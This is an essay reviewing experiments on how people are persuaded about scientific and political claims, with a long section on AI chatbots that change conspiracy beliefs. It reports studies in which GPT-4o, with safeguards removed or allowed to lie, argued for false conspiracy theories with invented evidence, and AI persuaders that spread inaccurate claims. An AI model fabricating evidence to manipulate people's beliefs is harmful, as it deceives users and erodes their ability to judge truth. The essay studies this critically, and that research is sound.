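Tappin, Berinsky and Rand acknowledge that different arguments might have given different results, and that participants learned the leader's position without the justifications that partisan media usually supply. Carl hears his radio host reject evolution and give three reasons why the biologists are wrong. Those reasons might do more to make a biologist's argument less persuasive to him than the host's opinion alone would.

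Two other features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about scientific claims. First, the leader opposed the argument rather than making it. People may listen to an argument their leader rejects and still ignore the same argument when it comes from an outlet they despise, so the experiment doesn't rule out the gate in the maize example. Second, the messages mixed evidence with appeals to values, as the waterboarding one did. Tappin and his colleagues think the messages may have worked by appealing to values and identities other than party, and someone persuaded by "America is better than that" has not assessed any evidence about interrogation.

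According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that leaders influence people because their positions contain useful information, not because people are blindly loyal. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit voters who give the argument some weight and then shift their answers slightly towards their party out of loyalty. An experiment can show that the effects of the argument and the leader's position add up without showing why either has an effect.

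*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party positions, while getting them to think harder did not. If information weakens the effect of a party's position, the party's position must also change the effect of the information, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding of no interaction. This may be because plain information affects people differently from an argument. If Ruth doesn't know what a bill contains, she can guess from who supports it. She no longer has to guess once somebody describes the bill, but she still does if she only hears an argument against it.

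If this account is right, people rely most on their favoured source when they know least about the subject, and they usually know little about the subject of a scientific claim. However, a policy's description can also reveal which party is behind it. An American who reads that a bill cuts Medicaid, for example, can probably name the party. Researchers should check whether people can guess the party from the description alone.

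### Changing only the name

Researchers can also keep the text the same and change only who it comes from. In *Celebrity Opinion Influences Public Acceptance of Human Evolution* (2018), Arnocky, Bozek and colleagues did this with short book recommendations. One praised a book in favour of evolution, another a book against it, and a third a novel. When 150 Canadian students each read one without a named reviewer, their acceptance of evolution was about the same whichever they had read.

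Another 360 students read the recommendations in what looked like a magazine. The reviewer was either the actor George Clooney or a made-up biology professor called George Rooney. The students then rated their agreement with 18 statements about evolution, each from 1 to 5. Arnocky and colleagues give the averages for the Clooney group and for both groups combined, from which we can estimate the averages for the professor's group.

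| Book recommended | Clooney | Professor (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of evolution | 80.5 | 80.0 |
| Novel | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| Against evolution | 70.7 | 78.0 |

Clooney's choice of book made a difference of almost 10 points. The professor's choice made a difference of about 2 points, which could be chance. In two further experiments, the choice between the two books about evolution made a difference of 5.7 points among 157 shoppers and library users who read Clooney's recommendation, and 6.3 points among 166 students who read a recommendation by the actress Emma Watson.

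I doubt this is a clear case of people following a celebrity instead of an expert. Clooney is much better known than Rooney, so the reviewers differed in fame as well as expertise. Students may also have ignored the biology professor because it is hard to believe that one would recommend a book against Darwin. A fairer comparison would use a famous biologist or an unknown actor.

The experiments also can't show whether a celebrity is more persuasive than a good argument, because they contained no good arguments. Arnocky and colleagues deliberately wrote superficial texts that would not persuade anyone by themselves. The evidence that these texts had no effect is weak. The readers of the two unsigned reviews about evolution differed by 0.8 points, but with 50 students in each group the true difference could plausibly be as large as 5 points, which is close to the effect in the shoppers' experiment.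 Some of the celebrities' apparent effect may therefore have come from the text.

A researcher can remove the argument completely by using meaningless statements. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) describes an experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues with 10,195 people in 24 countries. Participants rated the credibility of grand-sounding nonsense, such as a passage about exploring the cosmos as "an interface between faith and empathy". Some of it supposedly came from a particle physicist and some from a spiritual leader. In a sample of 301 participants that Guan selected to cover all the countries and levels of religiosity, nonsense credited to the physicist averaged 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, and nonsense credited to the spiritual leader averaged 3.69.

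The researchers named this the Einstein effect. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, an account by members of the same team, reports that it was strongest among atheists, while religious people tended to find significance in both speakers' words. The statements contained no evidence, so people could not have been responding to evidence. But the physicist's average rating was only just above the midpoint of the scale, so people were hardly convinced. It may also be reasonable to give a physicist's baffling statement the benefit of the doubt, because many true statements in physics baffle outsiders.

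The wording of the nonsense may matter too. Guan gave the same task to six AI language models, which mostly rated the spiritual leader as more credible until Guan rewrote the nonsense in the vocabulary of physics. Nobody has tried the physics version on people. Testing people on both versions would show whether they trust scientists in general or only when the scientists seem to be talking about their own subject.

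Trust in science can also make people believe things that scientists don't. In *Misplaced Trust*, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracín (2021) showed Americans false stories about a fictional virus created as a weapon and about genetically modified food causing cancer, some with scientific references and some without. People who trusted science were more likely to believe the versions with references. Reminding people of the value of critical evaluation reduced belief in the stories, but reminding them of the value of trusting science did not.

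These people were trying to defer to experts, and a few references were enough to mislead them. So asking Carl how much he trusts scientists doesn't show whether he can recognise one. The experiment randomly assigned the references but not people's trust in science, so those who trust science may have differed in other ways, such as how readily they believe what they read.

### Telling people that scientists agree, or explaining why

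Suppose Carl doubts that humans are warming the climate. A campaigner could tell him that nearly all climate scientists think humans are, which is testimony, or explain how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, which at least gives him a reason he can examine. If people rely on experts, testimony should work well even on those who understand nothing about the atmosphere.

The largest test of such consensus messages is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, by Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), with over 10,000 participants. The message moved people's estimates of how many scientists agree by about half a standard deviation. It moved their own beliefs about climate change by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and did not clearly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made little difference.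 The messages worked better on people who had been more mistaken about scientists' views. These people tended to be further to the political right and to trust climate scientists less.

Some people who deny that scientists agree are therefore probably mistaken, and not just expressing their identity, although a person can repeat a figure she has just read without believing it. The small change in people's own beliefs is harder to interpret. Many already accepted climate change, so their beliefs could not change much. Others may have believed the figure but not the scientists, or wondered who had calculated the figure.

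*Endorsements vs. information*, a report on a series of American experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that endorsements by partisan figures often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and that Trump's had opposite effects on different groups. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often increased that intention and rarely divided people. Because both had this effect, the results do not show whether people need to understand anything about a vaccine to want it.

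In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) first asked 270 park visitors and college students in San Diego to explain how global warming works. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody correctly described how the atmosphere absorbs infrared light, yet 80% accepted that the Earth was warming. Those who knew more were slightly more likely to accept it (a correlation of 0.22).

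Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation of global warming, which takes about two minutes to read. Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases let most visible light in but absorb infrared light on its way out, so the energy leaves more slowly. When people add more of these gases, the energy leaves even more slowly and the Earth warms.

In an online experiment with 80 students, average knowledge rose from 3.8 to 6.5 out of 9 and was still 6.3 about four days later. Acceptance of global warming, on a 1-to-9 scale, rose from 6.20 to 6.54 and then fell to 6.44. A more varied group of 38 adults started with less knowledge and gained about as much acceptance (from 6.3 to 6.6). When the researchers asked again after five or six days, 28 of them had kept that gain. In a high school, pupils who learned six key statistics alongside the explanation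 remembered more of the explanation 34 days later than pupils who learned six unrelated statistics.

People therefore gained a lot of knowledge but only a little acceptance. Conservatives gained about as much acceptance as liberals, which Ranney and Clark take as evidence against the idea that climate information polarizes them. But with only 38 people, the true correlation between conservatism and the gain in acceptance could be anywhere from roughly −0.35 to 0.3, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference between the two sides.

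It is also unclear what persuaded the readers. They had not measured any infrared light, so they were taking the steps of the explanation on trust, and many were students reading a text from their own university. Carl also learns from the explanation only how the gases could warm the Earth, not which observations show that they are doing so.

Two of Ranney and Clark's other experiments used statistics instead of an explanation. In one, people guessed seven figures about the climate and then saw the true values, which raised their acceptance of global warming from 6.4 to 6.8. One of the seven figures was about the scientific consensus, so this experiment mixed testimony with evidence. The other experiment used misleading figures of the kind publicised by groups who deny global warming. For example, the Earth did cool very slightly between 1940 and 1975, but this is weak evidence of the trend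 over more than a century. The misleading figures lowered Berkeley students' acceptance. The students responded to what looked like evidence, but evidently could not tell a fair selection from a misleading one. Anyone who gets their statistics from a favoured source is in the same position, because the source chooses which ones they see.

To compare the two approaches properly, a researcher should randomly assign people to four groups. One reads that scientists agree, one reads the explanation, one reads both, and one reads an unrelated text of the same length. A fifth group could read an explanation that sounds just as technical but omits a crucial step, such as why the gases stop infrared light more than visible light. If this version raises acceptance as much as the complete one, people are probably responding to the impression of expertise. If only the complete version works, some people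 must have followed the reasoning. The researcher would have to tell the fifth group afterwards what was missing, as Ranney and Clark did at length with the students who saw misleading figures.

### Common faults

Many researchers do not check how strong their arguments are, or they may choose the "strong" argument by testing which one persuades a trial group. In the second case, the experiment can only show that a text that persuaded one group also persuades another. The story of the farmer and his healthy cows might well persuade such a group more than ten feeding trials would. To test whether people understand evidence, researchers should instead ask specialists how well each argument supports the claim, without telling them which outlet will appear above it. The texts should also be similar in length and tone.

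Participants also have to believe that the source really said what the experiment attributes to it. When Cohen showed liberals both welfare plans side by side, he replaced six suspicious participants in the group that saw the party endorsements, but only one in the other group. Losing more people from one group than another can bias the result, because those who see through a surprising endorsement may be the ones who know most about politics. Experimenters can reduce this risk by choosing outlets that might plausibly have made the statement, or by finding real cases where they did.

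It also helps to ask people, after they answer the question about the claim, how much they trusted the source. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Americans read about proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight away from it. Hearing about the proposals from a member of their own party rather than the other party raised Republicans' trust in the speaker by 1.03 points out of 10, and Democrats' by 1.26. Support for the proposals rose by only 0.37 and 0.41 points. Without the question about trust, a researcher could not have known whether support changed little because people ignored the speaker or because the party labels barely affected their trust.

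Some experiments give a source its own arguments, as Cohen's quotations did. *How interest groups influence public opinion* notes that earlier studies of campaign groups failed to separate the effect of a group's name from that of its argument. People who read only that Greenpeace opposes a policy may still infer that the policy harms the environment, even if they don't like Greenpeace. Researchers can test whether the name changed people's factual beliefs or only their opinion by asking what they think the policy would do.

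Most of the experiments on party endorsements asked about policies, and the results may not carry over to scientific claims. If Ruth shares her party's values and has no time to study a welfare bill, following the party is a sensible way to get what she wants. But she can't work out from her values whether whales once had legs. Cohen did find in his fourth experiment that an endorsement changed what people assumed the policy would do, so parties can influence factual beliefs too. A researcher studying scientific claims should still ask about facts, such as deaths from nuclear power and coal, rather than policies.

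Finally, most researchers measure belief immediately after people read the text. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* points out that an effect that mostly disappears within ten minutes of the survey would not show that parties have much power over opinion. An argument's effect might last longer than an endorsement's because people can remember the reasons, or the endorsement's effect might last longer because people hear it again every evening on the news. Researchers can find out by measuring the same people's beliefs again a few weeks later and asking whether they remember the argument, the outlet, or neither.

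## Removing the facts from a persuasive conversation with an AI

Another way to find out why people change their minds is to start with something that persuades them and remove one part at a time. Suppose Ruth spends ten minutes talking Carl out of the idea that the moon landings were staged. She may succeed because she knows the facts, because she is friendly, because she talks a lot, or because Carl thinks she has no stake in the matter. A researcher could repeat the conversation with hundreds of people like Carl, leaving out the facts in one version and the friendliness in another, and see which version stops working. Testing every combination of the four parts in a factorial experiment would take 16 versions, while this method needs only five. However, it can miss a part that has a substitute. If facts and friendliness would each have been enough, removing either one changes nothing.

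Ruth could hardly hold hundreds of conversations that differ in only one respect, but an AI can come close. The method builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

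*Science*, which published the study, later warned readers of problems with it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the public data contained stray rows from a coding error, and the researchers had not screened participants exactly as they had described. The researchers report that a corrected analysis gives results of about the same size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

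### Which ingredient mattered

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) examined the components of these conversations in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they found credible and described their evidence for it. An AI condensed this into one statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then talked with an AI that had read their reasons, and rated the statement again. In the first experiment, the average rating before the conversation was 82.

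| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its messages short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Left the participant's evidence out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
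| Took the first rating before participants described their evidence | 10.3 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

The statement leaves out the participant's evidence so that the rating reflects belief in the claim alone. If Carl's statement said that the landings were staged because the flag waves, he might lower his rating after learning about the flag and still think the landings were staged.

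In the second experiment, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message written for that person. It fell by only 1.4 points in a control group that talked with the AI about something unrelated. People who first give a very high rating often give a slightly lower one the second time, but the control group's ratings fell so little that this explains little of the effect. Most people still believed their theory afterwards. Of those who had thought it more likely true than false, 23% thought it more likely false after the full conversation.

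Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard conversation. However, most of the other versions in the first experiment had about 130 participants each, so the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. For example, telling people about the AI's aim might have weakened the effect by as much as 6 points or strengthened it by as much as 2.5. Apparent neutrality, friendliness and length therefore probably do not account for most of the effect, but any of them could account for part of it.

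Taking away the facts also changed the AI's style. The conversations without facts contained fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and 91% of its first messages asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. This may have irritated participants who wanted to discuss physical evidence, such as the melting point of steel. Across the conversations, stories and appeals to empathy had little clear relation to how far belief fell, while factual rebuttals and citations were associated with larger falls. But the AI may have had more facts to offer against the weaker theories.

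A cleaner test would replace the facts with others that are just as specific but irrelevant, such as how much the rocket weighed and what the astronauts ate.

### Whether people deferred to the AI

Without facts, the AI still told participants that their theory was false. If participants had changed their minds only because they trusted the AI to be right, this should have lowered belief almost as much as the conversation with facts did. It lowered belief by only 3.8 points, so most of the effect depended on the AI giving reasons.

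Costello, Pennycook and Rand also tested deference more directly. Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. In data from 2,594 people, pooled from the second experiment and the two from 2024, each step up this scale added about 2 points to the effect, so someone who answered 6 would change by about 8.5 points more than someone who answered 2. The effect was still 10.7 points among people with low trust (one standard deviation below average).

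People who trusted AI may just have been easier to persuade, since nobody assigned them to trust it. Other researchers have therefore varied what people believe about the source. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Both groups talked to the same AI, and the label made no detectable difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience. But both groups could have been deferring to the source, because experts have authority too.

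In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that whom people thought they were talking to did affect how far their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell. It fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. None of these is an authority on viruses, but participants thought the supposed human was more neutral. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and who may have been the most sceptical participants. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that the conversations work because people regard AI as an authority.

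Distrust can weaken the effect too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read that its training data favoured the other party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The warning reduced the change in belief by 28%. One warning will not have convinced everybody, so the remaining 72% does not measure how much people would learn from a source they completely distrusted.

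Some of the misconceptions were popular on the left, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial, and others on the right, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The warning weakened persuasion in both parties, with no clear difference between them. In *Just the Facts*, the conversation's effect was 4.5 points smaller among Republicans than among Democrats, but this could be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 10 points smaller to 1 point larger. Religiosity made no clear difference either. Among people who said that most of their friends and family shared their theory, the conversation still lowered belief by about 7 points. If these people had only been expressing their identity, the AI's facts should have had little effect on their answers.

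### Facts that nobody checked

The facts persuaded people, but this does not mean that people understood the evidence. For example, the AI claimed that thousands of people would have had to keep faked moon landings secret for over 50 years. Carl can judge that from what he knows about people and secrets. The AI also claimed that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. This answers Carl's point about the waving flag very well, but only if there was a rod, and he has just the AI's word for that.

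Most of the AI's specific claims were like the one about the rod. In the first experiment, 47% of its claims were specific facts and only 4% were reasoning like the one about the secret. In the second, the figures were 37% and 16%. Participants therefore seem to have accepted the facts on the AI's word, then worked out for themselves whether those facts answered their reasons for believing the theory. Ranney and Clark's readers did much the same with an explanation of global warming.

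A fact is unverified when a person accepts it because a source states it. It becomes verified evidence when the person checks it against something independent of that source, such as a photograph, a measurement or a separate record. An unverified fact may well be true. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's checked claims in the 2024 study as true and none as false. Participants were right to believe these claims, but many might have believed invented ones just as readily.

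The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how much weight they gave to the AI's word. In the standard conversation of the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. If we treat these averages as one person's probabilities, the odds in favour of the theory fell from 80.5/19.5 to 69.6/30.4, or from about 4.1 to 2.3. The ratio is

4.1 / 2.3 ≈ 1.8.

This person reacted as if the AI were 1.8 times as likely to find such facts about a false theory as about a true one. Whether that is reasonable depends on how easily an AI can find equally convincing facts for a false theory.

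### An AI that argues for false claims

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and in most versions it was allowed to lie. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table gives the results for the three versions that used GPT-4o.

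| AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the AI could lie, it was about equally persuasive arguing for or against the theories. In the first row, belief rose from roughly 55 to 69 when the AI argued for the theory, which again gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them. One participant who was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence.

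One result suggested that true arguments had an advantage. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Perhaps a few people recognised a decisive objection, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

Telling the AI to use only true claims cut its success in promoting the theories by almost two-thirds, partly because in about 15% of these conversations it did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. Where it did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as effective as the standard model. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts. For example, the American government has run secret experiments on its citizens, and aircraft do leave white trails, but neither fact shows that the trails contain drugs. Someone who checked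 only whether these facts were true could still draw the wrong conclusion, so checking also has to include whether the facts support the claim and what the source has left out.

After the conversations that promoted a theory, another AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first version, belief fell by 19 points, to 6 points below where it had started. The person who had been 99% sure about the aircraft dropped to 10%. This is encouraging, but people who defer to a source also behave this way when the source reverses itself. The participants had learned that the first AI had misled them, and then accepted new facts they had not checked either.

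The number of facts seems to matter more than their accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied AI conversations about British politics with almost 77,000 adults. Across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, or clearly less so. The model and instructions estimated to be the most persuasive combination produced 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI lost its advantage over expert human persuaders when the researchers limited its output to a human pace.

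The short messages in *Just the Facts* contained 8.5 fewer claims per conversation and persuaded people just as well. This doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate of 0.3 points per claim, because at that rate we would expect a loss of only about 2.6 points, which the experiment was too small to detect.

### Letting people check

To separate the effect of sound evidence from that of plausible assertion, a researcher has to give people some way to tell them apart. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did this by showing some students the right answers. In one experiment, students answered 30 questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with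 others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. The table shows how many students gave up that answer.

| The AI's first four answers | Students saw the right answer after each question | Students did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who could not check the first four answers trusted an AI that was always wrong at least as much as one that was always right (48% versus 38%, a difference that could be chance). Those who could check learned which AI to trust, but did not get better at physics. After seeing the AI get four answers right, two-thirds of them let it talk them out of their own correct answer to the fifth question.

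The AI was still more persuasive when it gave reasons than when it only stated an answer. Of the students who saw only a message claiming to give the correct answer, 17% switched to the wrong one, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

In two earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues also found that students could sometimes recognise a false argument. The students first discussed a question they felt sure about. When the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Most people know less about whale fossils than these students knew about everyday physics, so they would probably find a false argument about whales harder to spot.

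Practice with an AI does not seem to teach people to judge news without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real or fake. An AI's help improved their accuracy by 21% while they had it, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15% lower than at the start. The decline may be partly because some participants grew bored.

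A tool for checking claims might help people judge evidence. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which such a tool made people more sceptical of what a chatbot told them. But someone who becomes equally sceptical of true and false claims is no better at judging evidence.

A better experiment would vary both the facts and the chance to check them. Suppose an AI argues that the genetically modified maize on sale is safe to eat. Some people get accurate results from feeding trials, others get equally convincing invented results, and a third group gets accurate but irrelevant facts, such as how much maize farmers grow. Half of each group can open the original trial reports during the conversation, and the researcher records who does. If people are judging the evidence, the irrelevant facts should hardly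 persuade them, and the invented results should become less persuasive to those who open the reports. If all three versions persuade people equally well, with or without the reports, a plausible assertion is enough to persuade them.

The experiment should include false claims on both sides, as Kahan's climate test does, so the researcher should also run it with an AI that argues the maize is harmful. Afterwards, she should test whether people understand the fact that persuaded them, then tell them which results she invented.

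## Telling biased reasoning from reasonable distrust

Suppose Ruth and Carl both read the reports of the maize trials. Ruth thinks the researchers did a good job, while Carl thinks they used too few animals and stopped too soon. Even if both had hoped for these conclusions, their disagreement wouldn't be enough to show motivated reasoning, which means assessing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach. Two people who only want to know whether the maize is safe could disagree in the same way.

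Ruth and Carl may have started with different beliefs. If Ruth's bathroom scales show 30 kilos, she decides that they are broken, not that she has lost half her weight. She is right to judge the instrument by its result. Carl was already fairly sure that modified maize is harmful, so he has the same kind of reason to suspect a fault in trials that found no harm. They may also differ over how far to trust the source, as they did with the newspaper's report on the weedkiller.

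Druckman and McGrath (2018) raise this objection about climate change in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. A popular explanation of why Democrats and Republicans disagree is that people reject information that contradicts what they already believe. Druckman and McGrath argue that most of the evidence fits another explanation equally well, which is that people want accurate beliefs but differ over which information is credible. Which explanation is right affects how to persuade Carl. A messenger he trusts may change his mind if he distrusts the current one, but if he is protecting a conclusion, he may reject the new messenger too.

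Random assignment does not remove the problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticise two common experimental designs in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but randomly vary what it found. In the other, they give everyone the same information but randomly vary which party endorses it, as Cohen did with his welfare plans. Changing the study's result affects both whether Carl likes it and whether it fits what he already believed. Changing the party affects both whether he wants to agree and how much he trusts the information. The experiments show that the change had an effect, but not which of these caused it.

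Although Carl's earlier beliefs can justify doubting a study, they can't justify misreporting what it found. They also can't justify ignoring the study completely, unless he thinks it would have reported the same result whatever the truth.

### Judging an expert by his conclusion

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, asked American adults to imagine that a friend wanted to read a book on a disputed subject, such as climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. They showed participants the author's photograph and a CV that included a doctorate from a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants also saw an extract from the book, which the researchers randomly varied to argue one side or the other.

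The researchers grouped participants by their values. Hierarchical individualists, who tend to be conservative, respect traditional authority and dislike interference with markets. Egalitarian communitarians, who tend to be liberal, want more equality and collective action. Both groups were much more likely to call the author a trustworthy expert when he took the side popular in their own group, although his CV was the same whichever side he took.

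But reasonable people would do this too. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that humans are causing global warming, and Carl thinks there is only a 10% chance of it. Both look at a professor's CV and decide there is an 80% chance that he is a real expert. They assume that he would be right 95% of the time if he is one, and 50% of the time if he isn't. The table shows how likely each of them should think it is that he is a real expert once they hear his conclusion.

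| The professor's conclusion | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing the warming | 87% | 53% |
| Humans are not causing the warming | 53% | 87% |

For Ruth, a real expert would deny human-caused warming with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, while a coin-tosser would do so with probability 0.5. Her confidence in a professor who denies it should therefore fall to

0.8 × 0.14 / (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 53%.

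So the pattern in the 2011 experiment does not by itself show that anyone was biased. A better test is whether Carl also changes his own estimate. When the professor says that humans are causing the warming, Carl should trust him less, but he should also raise his estimate from 10% to about 41%. If he trusts the professor less and keeps his estimate at 10%, he has dismissed more evidence than his doubts justify. To check this, a researcher has to ask people how much they trust the expert before they hear his conclusion, and what they believe about the claim both before and after.

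Even if everybody in the experiment was reasonable, the result helps explain why people disagree about what scientists think. If Ruth and Carl each count as experts mainly the scientists who agree with them, each will sincerely report that most experts share their view.

### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) avoided part of this problem by asking people only what some numbers showed. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study, which in one version was a trial of a new cream for skin rashes.

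| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

It is tempting to conclude that the cream works. Most people who used it got better (223 against 75), and more people got better with it than without it (223 against 107). But more than twice as many people used the cream as did not, so we have to compare the rates of recovery:

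- with the cream, 223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 75%
- without the cream, 107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 84%

People who used the cream were less likely to get better, so the right answer is that the cream made rashes worse. Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns counted the cities where crime had fallen and those where it had risen. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which changed the right answer from the ban cutting crime to the ban increasing it. They did the same with the skin cream table, and each person saw only one of the four versions.

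Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Of those in the top tenth, 75% solved the skin-cream problem but only 57% solved the gun problem. Politics made no clear difference to answers about the cream. For guns, the table shows how many percentage points more likely someone who scored seven on the numeracy test was to solve the problem than someone who scored three.

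| | The ban cut crime | The ban increased crime |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 32 (± 20) | 11 (± 20) |
| Conservative Republican | 3 (± 16) | 21 (± 16) |

Being good with numbers helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when they liked it than when they didn't. Among more numerate people, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people accepted the answer that first seemed right if they liked it, and did the arithmetic only if they didn't. They think reasoning this way can be in a person's interest, because one person's opinion on handguns has no effect on crime, but an opinion their friends reject could lose them those friends.

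The experiment is better evidence of bias than the one about experts, because distrusting research on guns is no reason to misread a table. But people's earlier beliefs may still have affected who bothered to do the arithmetic. Someone who expected the ban to cut crime would recheck numbers that seemed to show the opposite, whichever party she supported, just as an accountant rechecks a sum that looks wrong. If she checked only the results that surprised her, she would miss some mistakes, but she would not necessarily be defending a group.

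One unexpected result supports this interpretation. People with average political views and numeracy were about 26 percentage points more likely to solve the gun-ban problem when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban not to work. In this version, the tempting but wrong answer was that the ban worked, which may have made them check the data again.

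The main result was also imprecise. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points or as large as 36.

### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have mostly failed to find that numerate people are more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), found that people favoured results that suited their politics, but found no evidence that numerate people did so more. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog questioned whether this study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters have argued that a proper test needs a large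 sample of typical Americans, not whoever was easy to recruit.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to address this criticism. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and presented them as studies of gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

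People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved their accuracy by about 11 points per standard deviation whether or not they would like the answer. The two effects differed by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 4. The new data therefore rule out a difference as large as the one in the original experiment, which was roughly 10 points per standard deviation.

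For gun control alone, the results were in the opposite direction. A politically welcome answer helped people with below-average numeracy by 19 points and people with above-average numeracy by only 2, although this difference could be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that could also be due to chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues also asked people for their position on the subject beforehand. When they adjusted for whether the result fitted these earlier beliefs, the effect of politics fell only from 9 points to 8. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that something besides earlier beliefs contributed to the effect. If the researchers measured people's beliefs imprecisely, some of the effect of those beliefs would show up as an effect of politics. Some participants may also have reported what they thought about gun control instead of what the table showed.

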